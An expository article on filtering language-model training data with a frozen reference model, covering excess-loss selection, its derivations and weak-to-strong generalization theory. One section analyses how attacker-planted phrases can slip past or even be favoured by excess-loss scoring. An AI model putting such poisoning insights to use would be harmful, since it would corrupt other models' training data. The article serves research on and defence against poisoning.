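# Filtering training data with a reference model, and how far it limits the student

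## How a reference model chooses what a student learns from

Reference-model filtering is a method of choosing training data for a language model. A reference model, usually with its parameters frozen, scores a body of text, and a second model, the student, trains only on the text that scored well. Developers use the method to get a better student from the same amount of computation, and sometimes to keep particular knowledge out of the student. They often want the student to be stronger than the reference, so it matters whether the reference's mistakes limit the student. That depends on what passes from the reference to the student.

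A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. At each position in a document, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. Ordinary training averages the loss over all tokens, giving a token in a spam page the same weight as a token in a proof.

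One reason to filter is to improve the quality of the training data. The rule-based steps in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, removed 76 per cent of a pool drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Such rules can also remove good text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a common set of rules, at its usual thresholds, removed a lot of high-quality technical writing. The benefit of filtering may also shrink with scale. In the experiments of *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), the unfiltered pool gave better results than the filtered datasets once the model was large enough and trained for enough steps, which suggests that filtering for quality is mostly a way to save computation. The other reason to filter is safety. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed text so that the model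 would never acquire a chosen capability.

### Selective language modeling

Filtered documents still contain junk, such as timestamps, garbled symbols and page boilerplate. In *RHO-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) therefore selected individual tokens rather than whole documents, using a procedure they called selective language modeling. Researchers still compare newer methods with it, as in *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026). The procedure has three steps.

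First, the developer trains a reference model on curated text. For mathematics, Lin and colleagues used about 0.5 billion tokens, part of them written by GPT models and part curated by hand. Second, the frozen reference runs over a much larger corpus, here about 14 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, and yields a loss for every token $x_i$ given the tokens before it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{RM}(x_i) = -\log P_{RM}(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

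Third, the student trains on that larger corpus, but only some of the tokens count. Each token's score is its excess loss, the student's current loss minus the reference's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}(x_i) = \mathcal{L}_{\theta}(x_i) - \mathcal{L}_{RM}(x_i)$$

The procedure ranks the tokens in a batch by this score and keeps the top $k$ per cent, the selection ratio. With $N$ tokens, and an indicator $I_{k\%}$ that equals 1 for a kept token and 0 for any other, the training loss is

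$$\mathcal{L}_{SLM}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N \cdot k\%}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_{k\%}(x_i)\,\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i};\theta)$$

Lin and colleagues trained a student of 1.1 billion parameters on the 60 per cent of tokens with the highest excess loss, and a student of 7 billion on the top 70 per cent. The idea is that excess loss is high when the student still predicts a token badly but a model trained on good text predicts it well, so the student has something left to learn from that token, and it is probably worth learning.

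A batch of five tokens, with invented probabilities, shows the arithmetic. (Real batches in these experiments held a million.)

| Text before | Next token | Student's probability | Reference's probability | Student's loss | Reference's loss | Excess loss | Kept at 60%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The square root | of | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.00 | no |
| The square root of 49 is | 7 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.30 | 0.22 | 2.08 | yes |
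| So n is even. | Therefore | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.69 | 0.92 | yes |
| Post number | 4471 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 5.52 | 6.21 | −0.69 | no |
| The capital of Australia is | Sydney | 0.05 | 0.40 | 3.00 | 0.92 | 2.08 | yes |

The student's training loss is the mean of its losses on the three kept tokens, (2.30 + 1.61 + 3.00) / 3 = 2.30. Ordinary training would count all five tokens, and the post number, which nobody could predict, would make up 44 per cent of the total loss. Selection removes the post number, and it also removes "of", which the student already predicts well.

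The last row shows a weakness of excess loss. A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so excess loss depends only on how many times more probable a token is under the reference model than under the student. That ratio is eight for both "7" and "Sydney", so they get the same score, even though the capital of Australia is Canberra. The ranking is also relative, so the top 60 per cent of a batch would get through even if all the text were poor. It also shifts during training, because the student's loss on "7" falls while the reference's stays the same.

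Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) had already derived this score for whole examples, such as a picture with its label, in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*. They wanted to find the example in a large batch that would, if the student trained on it, most reduce the student's loss on a holdout set (data from the same source kept aside). Testing every candidate this way would take too much computation. They used Bayes' rule to show that, apart from terms that are the same for every candidate, the reduction equals the student's current loss on the example minus the loss it would have on that example after also learning from the holdout set. They then approximated the second loss with a separate model trained only on the holdout set. This model could be small and not very accurate.

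Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is mathematically identical, but their reference model is different. A model trained on a random holdout set has a high loss on examples that are mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual. A model trained on curated text also has a high loss on text unlike what the curators picked, so the score reflects their preferences as well as an estimate of noise.

### Other ways to score text

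The simplest alternative ignores the student and keeps the tokens with the lowest reference loss. On the batch above, at the same ratio, this rule keeps "of", "7" and "Therefore". It replaces "Sydney" with "of", although the student has nothing left to learn from "of". "Sydney" misses the cut only narrowly, by a margin that depends entirely on the invented numbers. Lin and colleagues tried this rule in a setting where they assumed no curated text was available and trained the reference on ordinary web mathematics.

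In the same setting they also scored tokens by the reference's uncertainty. The measure is entropy,

$$\mathcal{H}_{RM}(x_i) = -\sum_{k=1}^{V} P(t_k \mid x_{<i})\log P(t_k \mid x_{<i})$$

where the sum runs over all $V$ tokens $t_k$ in the vocabulary. Entropy is low when the reference puts nearly all its probability on one token and high when it spreads the probability over many. Lin and colleagues dropped the high-entropy positions, reasoning that if a trained model is still unsure there, the student is unlikely to learn much from them. The token that actually came next does not appear in the formula at all, so entropy scores the context and is blind to how the author continued it. They also tried keeping only the tokens that passed on both loss and entropy.

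Most data selection works on whole documents. *CCNet* (2019) introduced a filter that scores web text by its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, under a small statistical model trained on a target domain. *When Less is More* (2023) ranked documents by their perplexity under a separate reference model and compared keeping the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. This comparison makes sense because some of the most predictable text on the web is boilerplate. *DataComp-LM* (2024) filters with a light classifier rather than a next-token predictor. The classifier is trained on examples of text that the developers had labelled as good. Each document's score is the probability the classifier gives to the "good" label, and the filter removes documents below a percentile threshold. Current pipelines apply these methods in sequence. The Beam developers, for instance, ran rules first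 and then separate quality classifiers for English web text, science and code.

A classifier can also mark text for removal because of its subject. Rathi and Radford wanted to keep models from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while still letting them learn biology. No one had labelled medical content token by token, so they made labels with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features with describable meanings. They selected 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if at least two of these were active at four standard deviations above their mean. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which at least one was active at all. They trained a small classifier on 8.2 million tokens labelled this way, using context on both sides of each token, and filtered the whole training set with it. On held-out web text,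 its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.894 out of 1. The classifier identifies tokens by topic regardless of accuracy, so the filter removes both correct and false sentences about catheters.

### Masking a token or replacing it

A document filter deletes the documents it rejects. Deleting words within a document can change the meaning of a sentence, so selective language modeling uses loss masking instead. The student still receives the full text as context, but unselected tokens contribute nothing to the loss. If "49" had not been selected in the example above, it would still have been part of the context when the student learned to predict "7".

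Rathi and Radford compared masking with a harsher treatment, in which they replaced each token the classifier had marked for removal with a special placeholder and masked the loss there too. Masking alone does not train the student to produce the rejected tokens, but it leaves them in the input, which keeps the context coherent. The student may still build up internal representations of the masked material, since it can use that material to predict what follows. The placeholder prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

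### Selection and distillation

It is tempting to think of the reference as a teacher and the student as its pupil. In distillation, the standard technique for training one model on another's outputs, that is about right. The student's loss at each position is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{V} P_{RM}(t_k \mid x_{<i})\log P_{\theta}(t_k \mid x_{<i})$$

and the student minimises it by reproducing the reference's probabilities exactly, mistakes included. In selection the target is the token that some author wrote.

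In the Australian example, suppose the reference gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.40 and "Canberra" 0.35. A distilled student learns those two probabilities whichever answer the page contains, while a selected student learns from the text of the pages that pass the filter. If the selected student gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.05, a page with the right answer has an excess loss of 1.95 and passes nearly as easily as a page with the wrong one. The answer the student learns then depends largely on how often each one occurs in the text that passed, which the reference did not write.

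The contrast is not absolute, though. Udandarao, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024), in *Active Data Curation Effectively Distills Large-Scale Multimodal Models*, worked with models that match pictures to captions, and showed that selection by a reference is itself a form of distillation. Suppose that the chance of picking an example $x$ is proportional to $p(x)$, the probability the reference gives to the true match, and let $q(x)$ be the student's probability for it. The example's expected contribution to the student's loss is then

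$$\frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\cdot\bigl(-\log q(x)\bigr)$$

where $Z$ is a normalising constant. This is the distillation loss with every term struck out except the one for the real label. The reference can turn the weight of a human label up or down, and it cannot put forward a label of its own. Udandarao and colleagues see an advantage here, because people and models make different mistakes and the student learns most from examples on which they agree. Where they agree on something false, this protection is gone. The equation holds for random sampling in proportion to the reference's probability; a hard cut at the top 60 per cent by excess loss is a rougher relative of it.

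### Two ceilings

The worry that a student cannot surpass its reference combines two claims. The capability ceiling is the claim that the student cannot do tasks better than the reference can, such as solving more problems or writing better code. The discernment ceiling is the claim that the student cannot tell sound text from subtly wrong or planted text where the reference cannot. A blind spot is a kind of error that the reference scores the same as sound text, and the "Sydney" row shows a small one.

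A student could outscore its reference model on tests and still fail to spot the errors that the reference misses. The student may have more parameters, and in the mathematics experiments it trained on billions of selected tokens, while the reference trained on half a billion curated ones. If most of the selected text is sound, the student's test scores will rise, and a few confidently stated falsehoods will barely affect the average. A student that never outscores its reference may just be small or undertrained, so its low scores are also little evidence of which errors it can spot.

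A filter can also fail without the student failing. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that the DataComp-LM classifier, applied directly, would keep 89.7 per cent of the output of Iocaine, a tool that feeds generated nonsense to AI crawlers, though earlier steps in the full pipeline catch all of it. The discernment ceiling is a claim about whether a student trained on such text would come to treat it as normal or would learn enough from the rest of its data to assign it a low probability.

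A language model can do a task well and still be poor at judging whether it was done well. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) tested more than 50 models in 30 languages and found that models which translated competently were close to chance at spotting grammatical errors. The best model's judgments had a correlation of 0.36 with the right answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the models usually erred by accepting a bad sentence. Linguists had picked the sentences that current models found hardest, so the figure overstates how badly models do on everyday errors.

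Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that a model's ability to produce a fact and its ability to judge it can each lag behind the other. They taught invented facts to eight models, which could recognise a fact as true before they could produce it. When the researchers then trained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. Neither study involved filtered training data, and both asked models for explicit verdicts, whereas a reference model acts through its loss. The studies are still a reason to test the two ceilings separately. Testing the discernment ceiling means finding errors that the reference demonstrably scores like sound text, then checking whether the student's own losses differ between the two.

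## What the selection rule can and cannot see

Excess loss scores a token using only two numbers, its probability under the student and its probability under the reference. Which errors get through depends on how much can be learned by comparing them. The comparison was originally derived for a precise question about training, and the version in use today is suited to a somewhat different one.

### The derivation of reducible holdout loss

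Mindermann and colleagues called their method reducible holdout loss selection, or RHO-LOSS. Write $\mathcal{D}_t$ for the data the student has seen so far, and $\mathcal{D}_{ho}$ for the holdout set, with inputs $\mathbf{x}^{ho}$ and labels $\mathbf{y}^{ho}$. Each candidate is an input $x$ with a label $y$, which in a language model are the preceding text and the next token. The best candidate is the one that maximises

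$$\log p(\mathbf{y}^{ho}\mid \mathbf{x}^{ho};\ \mathcal{D}_t\cup(x,y))$$

Bayes' rule swaps the roles of the candidate and the holdout set:

$$\log p(\mathbf{y}^{ho}\mid \mathbf{x}^{ho};\ \mathcal{D}_t\cup(x,y))=\log\frac{p(y\mid x;\ \mathcal{D}_{ho},\mathcal{D}_t)\;p(\mathbf{y}^{ho}\mid \mathbf{x}^{ho};\ \mathcal{D}_t)}{p(y\mid x;\ \mathcal{D}_t)}$$

The equation assumes that an input without its label carries no information about any other label. The second factor in the numerator is the same for every candidate, so it has no effect on the ranking. What remains is a difference between two losses,

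$$\ell_{t}-\ell_{t+ho}$$

where $\ell_{t}$ is the student's current loss on the candidate's label and $\ell_{t+ho}$ is the loss it would have after also learning the holdout set.

Suppose the student gives a candidate's label a probability of 0.2, and would give it 0.6 if it had also learned the holdout set. Then training on the candidate would make the holdout labels jointly three times as probable, reducing their total loss by ln 3, or about 1.1. An earlier workshop version, *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning* (Mindermann, Razzak and colleagues, 2021), explains this through pointwise mutual information, which is symmetric, so learning the candidate raises the log-probability of the holdout labels by as much as learning the holdout set raises that of the candidate's label.

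Nobody can compute this exactly for a neural network, so the method makes three approximations: ordinary gradient descent in place of Bayesian updating, a frozen reference model trained only on the holdout set, and a reference model smaller than the student.

To measure the effect of the approximations, Mindermann and colleagues built the most faithful version of the rule they could run, an ensemble of five networks retrained to convergence after every step. The data were handwritten digits with noise in 10 per cent of the labels. A single network ranked the examples much as the ensemble did, with a rank correlation of 0.75. Freezing the reference lowered the correlation to 0.63, and using a reference with a quarter of the parameters lowered it to 0.51. Part of the drop occurs because the models train on different examples and so diverge. Even so, the practical rule agrees only moderately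 with the rule that the derivation supports, even on this easy dataset.

Freezing the reference is the approximation that matters most for the ceilings. In the exact formula, the second model has trained on the holdout set as well as everything the student has trained on, so it improves as the student does. A frozen reference does not improve, so the student can overtake it, and from then on correct answers can have a negative score. Mindermann and colleagues had good reason to freeze it. When they kept updating the reference on the selected data, it got worse, because examples chosen to suit the student did not suit the reference.

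According to the workshop version, freezing the reference is reasonable if the student has trained on far less data than the holdout set contains, or if the reference has too little capacity to absorb the extra data. Neither condition holds in the mathematics experiments of Lin and colleagues. Their reference trained on half a billion curated tokens, while the smaller student trained on about nine billion selected ones, and both started from the same base model. The method may still work there, but this derivation doesn't explain why. In *Model Steering*, Wei, Lin and colleagues (2025) object more generally that the derivation offers some intuition for the score but no guarantee that selecting by it improves performance on new data.

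A second derivation fits curated text better. In *CoLoR-Filter*, Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ask which subset of a large corpus would make a sample of target text most probable, where the target can differ from the corpus. They also apply Bayes' rule, then replace each average over possible models with a single trained model. One is a general model, and the other is the same model after further training on the target text. A passage's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two models give it. Since Lin and colleagues start the student and the reference from the same base model, their excess loss at the first training step is the same kind of ratio, applied to a token. The two methods diverge as the student learns, because both models in CoLoR-Filter stay frozen.

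Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out a drawback of their simplification, which is that it scores each passage independently. Nothing in the score favours a varied dataset, and a thousand copies of a passage would all score the same. They rely on removing duplicates beforehand. With excess loss, the student's loss falls as it learns from the first copies, so later copies score lower.

### Redundancy, noise and consistent errors

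The selection rule gives useless examples low scores for different reasons. A redundant example is one that the student already predicts well. The reference's loss is never below zero, so excess loss cannot exceed the student's loss, and a token to which the student gives a probability of 0.95 scores at most about 0.05. A noisy example has a random wrong label. The holdout set doesn't help predict that label, so the reference's loss is also high, and subtracting it cancels most of the student's loss. The same happens to an outlier, an input unlike most of the data, because the holdout set has few examples near it. In their image experiments, Mindermann and colleagues found that the rule avoided most deliberately corrupted labels.

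Fan and Jaggi (2023) write in *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* that redundant text has a low loss under both models, while noise and outliers have a high loss under both. Subtracting one loss from the other removes this distinction, so a score near zero can mean that both models predict the token well or that neither does.

The argument about noise also assumes that the errors are random. A misconception that many websites repeat is predictable, and a random holdout set contains it in about the same proportion as the training data. The reference model therefore learns it, and the rule treats it as something learnable that the student hasn't learned yet. A curated holdout set may leave it out, but only if the curators recognised the error.

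Whether an example counts as an outlier depends on the holdout set. *REDUCR* (2023) repeats the Bayesian derivation with a separate holdout set for each class, so a single image has a different excess loss for each one. It also adds a term for how badly the model is doing on that class's holdout data. Mindermann and colleagues had warned that selection might neglect rare groups, because they contribute little to the overall holdout loss. They suggested training the reference model on unbiased data, which would help with a bias that developers know about.

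### One context with two possible tokens

A small illustrative model, not taken from any of the papers, shows how the rule limits what the student learns.

Take one context that occurs many times in the corpus. The true next token follows it 90 per cent of the time and a wrong alternative the other 10 per cent. The reference gives the true token 60 per cent and the alternative 40. The student learns this context independently of all others, in very small steps, and starts with a low probability for the true token. For now the rule keeps every token whose excess loss is above a fixed cut-off $c$. Write $r$ for the reference's probability of a token and $p$ for the student's. Excess loss is then

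$$\ln\frac{r}{p}$$

and the rule keeps the token only while

$$p< r\,e^{-c}$$

With $c=0$, the student trains on the true token until it gives that token 60 per cent. Above that, the rule stops selecting the true token and starts selecting the alternative, because the student now gives the alternative less than the reference's 40 per cent. Training on the alternative pushes the student back, so it settles at 60 per cent. How often each token occurs in the corpus affects how quickly the student gets there, but not where it settles.

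A lower cut-off gives the student more room:

| Cut-off $c$ | Student trains on the true token while giving it | Student trains on the alternative while giving the true token | Where the student settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | less than 49% | more than 67% | 49%, if it started lower |
| 0 | less than 60% | more than 60% | 60% |
| −0.2 | less than 73% | more than 51% | about 73% |
| −0.405 | less than 90% | more than 40% | 90% |

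With a cut-off of −0.2, the student trains on both tokens while it gives the true token a probability between 51 and 73 per cent. Ordinary training in that range pulls the probability towards the corpus frequency of 90 per cent, until the rule stops selecting the true token at 73 per cent. At −0.405 the limit reaches the corpus frequency, and lowering the cut-off further changes nothing. A positive cut-off creates a range in which the student trains on neither token, so a student that starts below that range stops short of the reference.

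The previous section distinguished selection from distillation by its targets, which human authors wrote. With a cut-off of zero, the two methods still lead to the same result. The rule stops using each target once the student matches the reference, so the student ends up with the reference's probabilities, just as a distilled student would. This can help the student. If the reference gave the true token 90 per cent, the student would reach 90 per cent even if only half the pages had that token.

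The student picks up the reference's blind spots in the same way. Suppose the reference cannot tell a right date from a wrong one and gives each 50 per cent, while 90 per cent of the pages have the right date. With a cut-off of zero, the student also settles at 50 per cent. It needs a cut-off of −0.59 to reach the 90 per cent found in the pages.

### When the cut-off moves

In practice, training rarely uses a fixed cut-off. Lin and colleagues keep a fixed share of tokens, as do the fine-tuning methods that *ssToken* (2025) describes, so the cut-off rises or falls to maintain that share.

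Suppose a batch consisted only of the context above, with the reference again at 60 per cent, and the rule kept the top 60 per cent of tokens. Once the student passes the reference, the wrong alternative ranks first and the rule keeps every instance of it. It makes up only 10 per cent of the batch, so true tokens fill the other 50 percentage points. The student then trains on a mixture that is five-sixths true and settles at 83 per cent. Because the rule fixes the share of tokens kept, not the cut-off, the cut-off has drifted to −0.33.

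This result agrees with *Model Steering*, in which Wei and colleagues show that top-$k$ selection corresponds to minimising the average of the $k$ largest excess losses, a kind of worst-case training. In this one context, that average is lowest at exactly 83 per cent. They add that existing methods, which rank examples within small batches, do not necessarily minimise the average over the whole dataset.

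Once the student is more accurate than the reference, it sees the wrong answer more often than the answer occurs in the corpus. Here, the wrong answer's share rises from 10 per cent of the corpus to 17 per cent of the training mixture. In the Australian example, suppose the student has learned the capital and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.05, while the reference still gives them 0.35 and 0.40. A page with the right answer now has an excess loss of −0.94 and a page with the wrong one has 2.08, so the rule favours the page that contradicts what the student has learned.

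The cut-off in an ordinary batch depends on thousands of other contexts. Lin and colleagues found that during normal training on web mathematics, 26 per cent of tokens showed a clear fall in loss and 51 per cent had a low loss throughout. A selection ratio of 60 per cent must therefore include many tokens that the student has little left to learn from. This suggests that the cut-off is near or below zero for much of the training, which would leave the student some room to improve on the reference. The percentages are only a rough guide, because they describe the model's loss under ordinary training, not its excess loss.

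The other contexts can also make the student worse at a subject. Fan and Jaggi scored text by how much a small model's loss fell between an early and a late point in its training, a measure related to excess loss. When they ranked seven sources together, most of the top-scoring samples came from Wikipedia and two web collections, while samples from the programming sites GitHub and Stack Exchange mostly fell in the bottom quarter. The student predicted text from both sites and from arXiv less well than one trained on random samples, although its average across all sources improved. Their models had only about 100 million parameters, but the problem doesn't depend on size, because a single ranking treats scores from different kinds of text as comparable.

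Unlike the one-context model, a real student also uses what it learns in one context to make predictions in another. It might learn long multiplication from pages where the reference is confident, and then give the right product a high probability on a page where the reference is unsure. The rule will not train the student on that product, but it doesn't remove what the student learned elsewhere. Training pushes that probability back down only if some pages have a wrong answer at that point, since those tokens score highly. So generalization can most easily help a student surpass the reference where the corpus contains few plausible errors.

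Generalization can also make the student worse at text the rule rejects. Lin and colleagues report that training only on selected tokens moved the student quickly towards the reference's domain, while its loss on the unselected tokens rose significantly. Much of that text is junk, and they saw no adverse effects from the rise. But a rare true answer among the unselected tokens could also become less probable, and the average score on mathematics tests would hardly change.

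### Scoring with the reference alone

Ranking tokens by the reference's loss, with no reference to the student's, has a harsher effect. In the original one-context example, the true token has a reference loss of 0.51 and the alternative 0.92. A fixed cut-off of 0.7 keeps the true token and removes every instance of the alternative, so the student heads towards 100 per cent. (A fixed cut-off is a fair assumption here, since one context barely affects the ranking of a large mixed batch.)

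Now suppose the reference gives the true token a probability of 40 per cent and the alternative 60 per cent. The same cut-off removes every occurrence of the true token, although that token follows the context 90 per cent of the time, and training pushes the student towards certainty in the wrong answer. Excess loss with a cut-off of zero would leave the student at 40 per cent on the true token. Unlike a score from the reference alone, excess loss includes the student's own loss, so when a token becomes less probable under the student, its score rises and it returns to training.

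The rule is also inefficient, because it keeps text that the student already knows. Mindermann and colleagues reported in the workshop version that choosing images by low reference loss avoided mislabelled ones but gave no better accuracy than choosing at random. Lin and colleagues found that keeping the 70 per cent of text tokens with the lowest reference loss raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 21.5 to 23.9 per cent, but keeping only 50 per cent lowered it to 20.7. The drop could equally come from the tighter filter removing sound but unusual text or from training on fewer tokens.

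Entropy behaves differently, because it depends only on the context and not on which token the author wrote. The reference therefore affects where the student learns, but not which answer it learns there. If the reference puts 60 per cent on one token and 40 on the other, the entropy is 0.67 for both, so the rule keeps both or drops both. If it keeps them, the student learns the corpus mixture of 90 to 10. Swapping the reference's two probabilities changes nothing. Even a reference that gives the true token 1 per cent and the alternative 99 does no harm in this context, since its entropy is only 0.06 and the rule keeps everything.

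That neutrality has drawbacks both where the reference is unsure and where it is confident. Where it is unsure, the rule drops sound text along with everything else, including names, dates and new results, which tend to occur where many continuations are possible. Where it is confident, the rule keeps whatever the author wrote, including a planted continuation, and cannot remove the planted text without also removing ordinary text that follows the same context. Lin and colleagues got their best result in this setting, 24.8 per cent, by requiring tokens to pass on both loss and entropy, but such a combined rule again removes answers to which the reference gives a low probability.

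A rule can instead measure how surprising a token is for its context. A probability of 0.05 is unremarkable when twenty continuations are equally likely, but surprising when another token is nearly certain. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) scaled the range of acceptable probabilities by the entropy at each position and found that fixed ranges, such as 0.1 to 0.9, discarded useful tokens that the scaled rule kept. The experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own output. The result supports measuring surprise relative to context, but a token that is surprising by this measure may still be either a mistake or a discovery.

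### A new fact and a planted phrase

The hardest case for any of these scores is text that the reference has no basis for scoring. For example, a student might give a probability of 0.001 to each of three tokens. The first is part of a true fact that is newer than the reference's training data. The second is part of a phrase that an attacker planted in the corpus and that does not appear in the reference's training data. The third is part of another planted phrase, which the reference learned from its own training data.

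| Token | Student's probability | Reference's probability | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New true fact | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Planted phrase the reference has not met | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Planted phrase the reference has learned | 0.001 | 0.5 | 6.2 |

The new fact and the unfamiliar planted phrase have the same score, so no cut-off can keep one and reject the other. A strict cut-off keeps the student from learning either. Loosening it slightly helps little, because the limit is a multiple of the reference's probability. At −0.2, the student can raise the fact's probability from 0.001 to about 0.0012. Reaching 0.5 would require a cut-off of −6.2, which would also admit the planted phrase.

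Generalization can make this worse. A true fact often fits with other facts, so a student that learns the surrounding subject may assign it a probability of 0.01 before training on it directly. An arbitrary planted phrase has no such support and stays at 0.001. The student's loss is now correctly lower on the true fact, but this reduces the fact's excess loss to −2.3 while the planted phrase's stays at 0, so the rule ranks the planted phrase higher.

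Developers have interpreted high reference loss in opposite ways. RHO-LOSS treats it as a sign of noise or irrelevance. *ReGATE* (2025), a method for training models on images and video, uses a reference that receives only text and keeps the half of the tokens with the highest reference loss. In answers to questions about a video, words such as "mixing" and "reflective" are hard to guess without seeing it, so high loss on those words indicates what the student should learn from the video. This interpretation works because the developers know what their reference lacks. With a general web corpus, nobody knows in advance whether the reference failed on a token because the text was wrong or because it was new.

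The selection rule ranks the planted phrase that the reference has learned first, because the score favors tokens that the reference predicts well and the student does not. When the student gives a token a probability of 0.001, the maximum score is 6.9. The phrase scores close to that, far above the 2.08 of the top tokens in the example batch. With a cut-off of zero, the student trains on the phrase wherever it occurs until it gives the phrase a probability of 0.5.

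Whether a reference model learns planted text depends on where its training data came from. A random holdout set will contain the phrase if it is common enough in the corpus. The training data will also contain it if a developer trains the reference on the same corpus it later scores, as Lin and colleagues did when they assumed that no curated text was available. Careful curation lowers the risk, but a reference trained only on a narrow set of approved text also gives low probabilities to more text that is true and new. Comparing two references with separate training data would reveal a phrase that only one of them had learned, since their losses on it would differ by 6.2. Their losses would still be similar on the new fact and on a planted phrase that was in neither training set.

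## Theorems and tests on learning from an imperfect judge

The one-context model leaves out generalization, which is the most likely way for a student to surpass its reference. Most of the theory about this comes from a related problem, in which a strong model trains on answers generated by a weaker one. These students regularly outperform their supervisors, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. They do so even though they seem worse off than students trained on filtered text, since every answer they train on comes from the weak model.

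### Students that outperform their supervisors

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, using a small model in place of the person. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they separately fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels. The models were from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

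Their main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student trained on weak labels}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{student trained on correct labels}-\text{weak supervisor}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. In a side experiment on images, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 classifier with an accuracy of 56.6 per cent. A student built on a much stronger vision model reached 64.2 per cent with AlexNet's labels and 74.9 per cent with correct ones. It gained 7.6 points out of a possible 18.3, a PGR of 0.42.

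The results varied a great deal by task:

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 text-classification benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises | An extra loss term for confidence |
| Best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models are close in size | PGR falls | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
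| Which chatbot reply people preferred | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little improvement | First training the student on the dialogues without the preferences |

PGR is an average over a test set, so it is evidence about the capability ceiling. The examples that the supervisor got wrong are more useful for studying the discernment ceiling. With plain fine-tuning, the student agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so it must have repeated some of the supervisor's errors. If a supervisor is right on 70 per cent of examples and the student agrees with it on 80 per cent, the student has repeated at least a third of the supervisor's errors.

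The student copied more of the weak model's errors as training went on. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 points to the performance gap recovered (PGR) on the text benchmarks, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error and also concludes that the student should avoid excessive training on weak labels.

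Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that one pretrained model's errors are hard for another to fit, at least with limited data. Their confidence term exploits this by rewarding the student for being sure of its own prediction, even when the label contradicts it. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the term raised the median PGR on the text benchmarks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80, mostly because the student copied fewer mistakes.

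A student's internal activations can also encode the right answer while its output repeats a wrong label. On a subset of the text tasks, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned students on weak labels and then used correct labels to train a linear classifier on the students' activations. The classifier averaged 78 per cent accuracy, compared with 72 per cent for the same kind of classifier on models that had not been fine-tuned on weak labels, so training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to extract. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82 per cent.

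The extra knowledge in these experiments came from pretraining, which did not involve the weak supervisor. Burns and colleagues point out that the student's pretraining text, written by humans, probably already covered many of the tasks, so the results may be too optimistic about knowledge that no person has written down. In filtering, a student that starts from a general base model, as in the mathematics experiments of Lin and colleagues, also has a source of knowledge independent of the filter, whereas a student trained from scratch on filtered text can learn only from the text that the filter kept.

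### Which errors carry over

Whether a student averages away its supervisor's mistakes can depend on which labels are wrong. Burns and colleagues tested this on a set of science questions, using artificial labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places. In one version, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its judgements exactly, and the student barely improved on the supervisor. In another, the researchers flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, and the student became much more accurate than its labels.

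They then tested both kinds of error together by adding random errors to the labels of a supervisor that the student could reproduce. The student was roughly as accurate as the supervisor had been before the noise was added. This is the clearest case of a ceiling in their paper, because the student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

In an extreme version of the test, the researchers made copying trivial by writing the supervisor's answer into every prompt. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

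Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a result that explains this pattern for numerical predictions. They call the student's remaining error on the supervisor's labels the misfit, and show that

$$\text{student's true error}\ \le\ \text{supervisor's true error}-\text{misfit}$$

Errors here are average squared differences. The theorem holds for any supervisor, given three assumptions about the student. The set of functions the student can learn must be convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two functions in the set is also in the set. The set must contain the true function, and training must find the function in the set closest to the supervisor's labels. The first condition holds when a developer freezes a network and trains only a final linear layer.

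The proof treats each function as a point, with squared error as squared distance. The supervisor's function may lie outside the learnable set, and the student moves to the nearest point in the set. At that point, the angle between the directions to the supervisor and to the truth must be at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a small step towards the truth would also bring the student closer to the supervisor. Pythagoras' theorem then gives the inequality.

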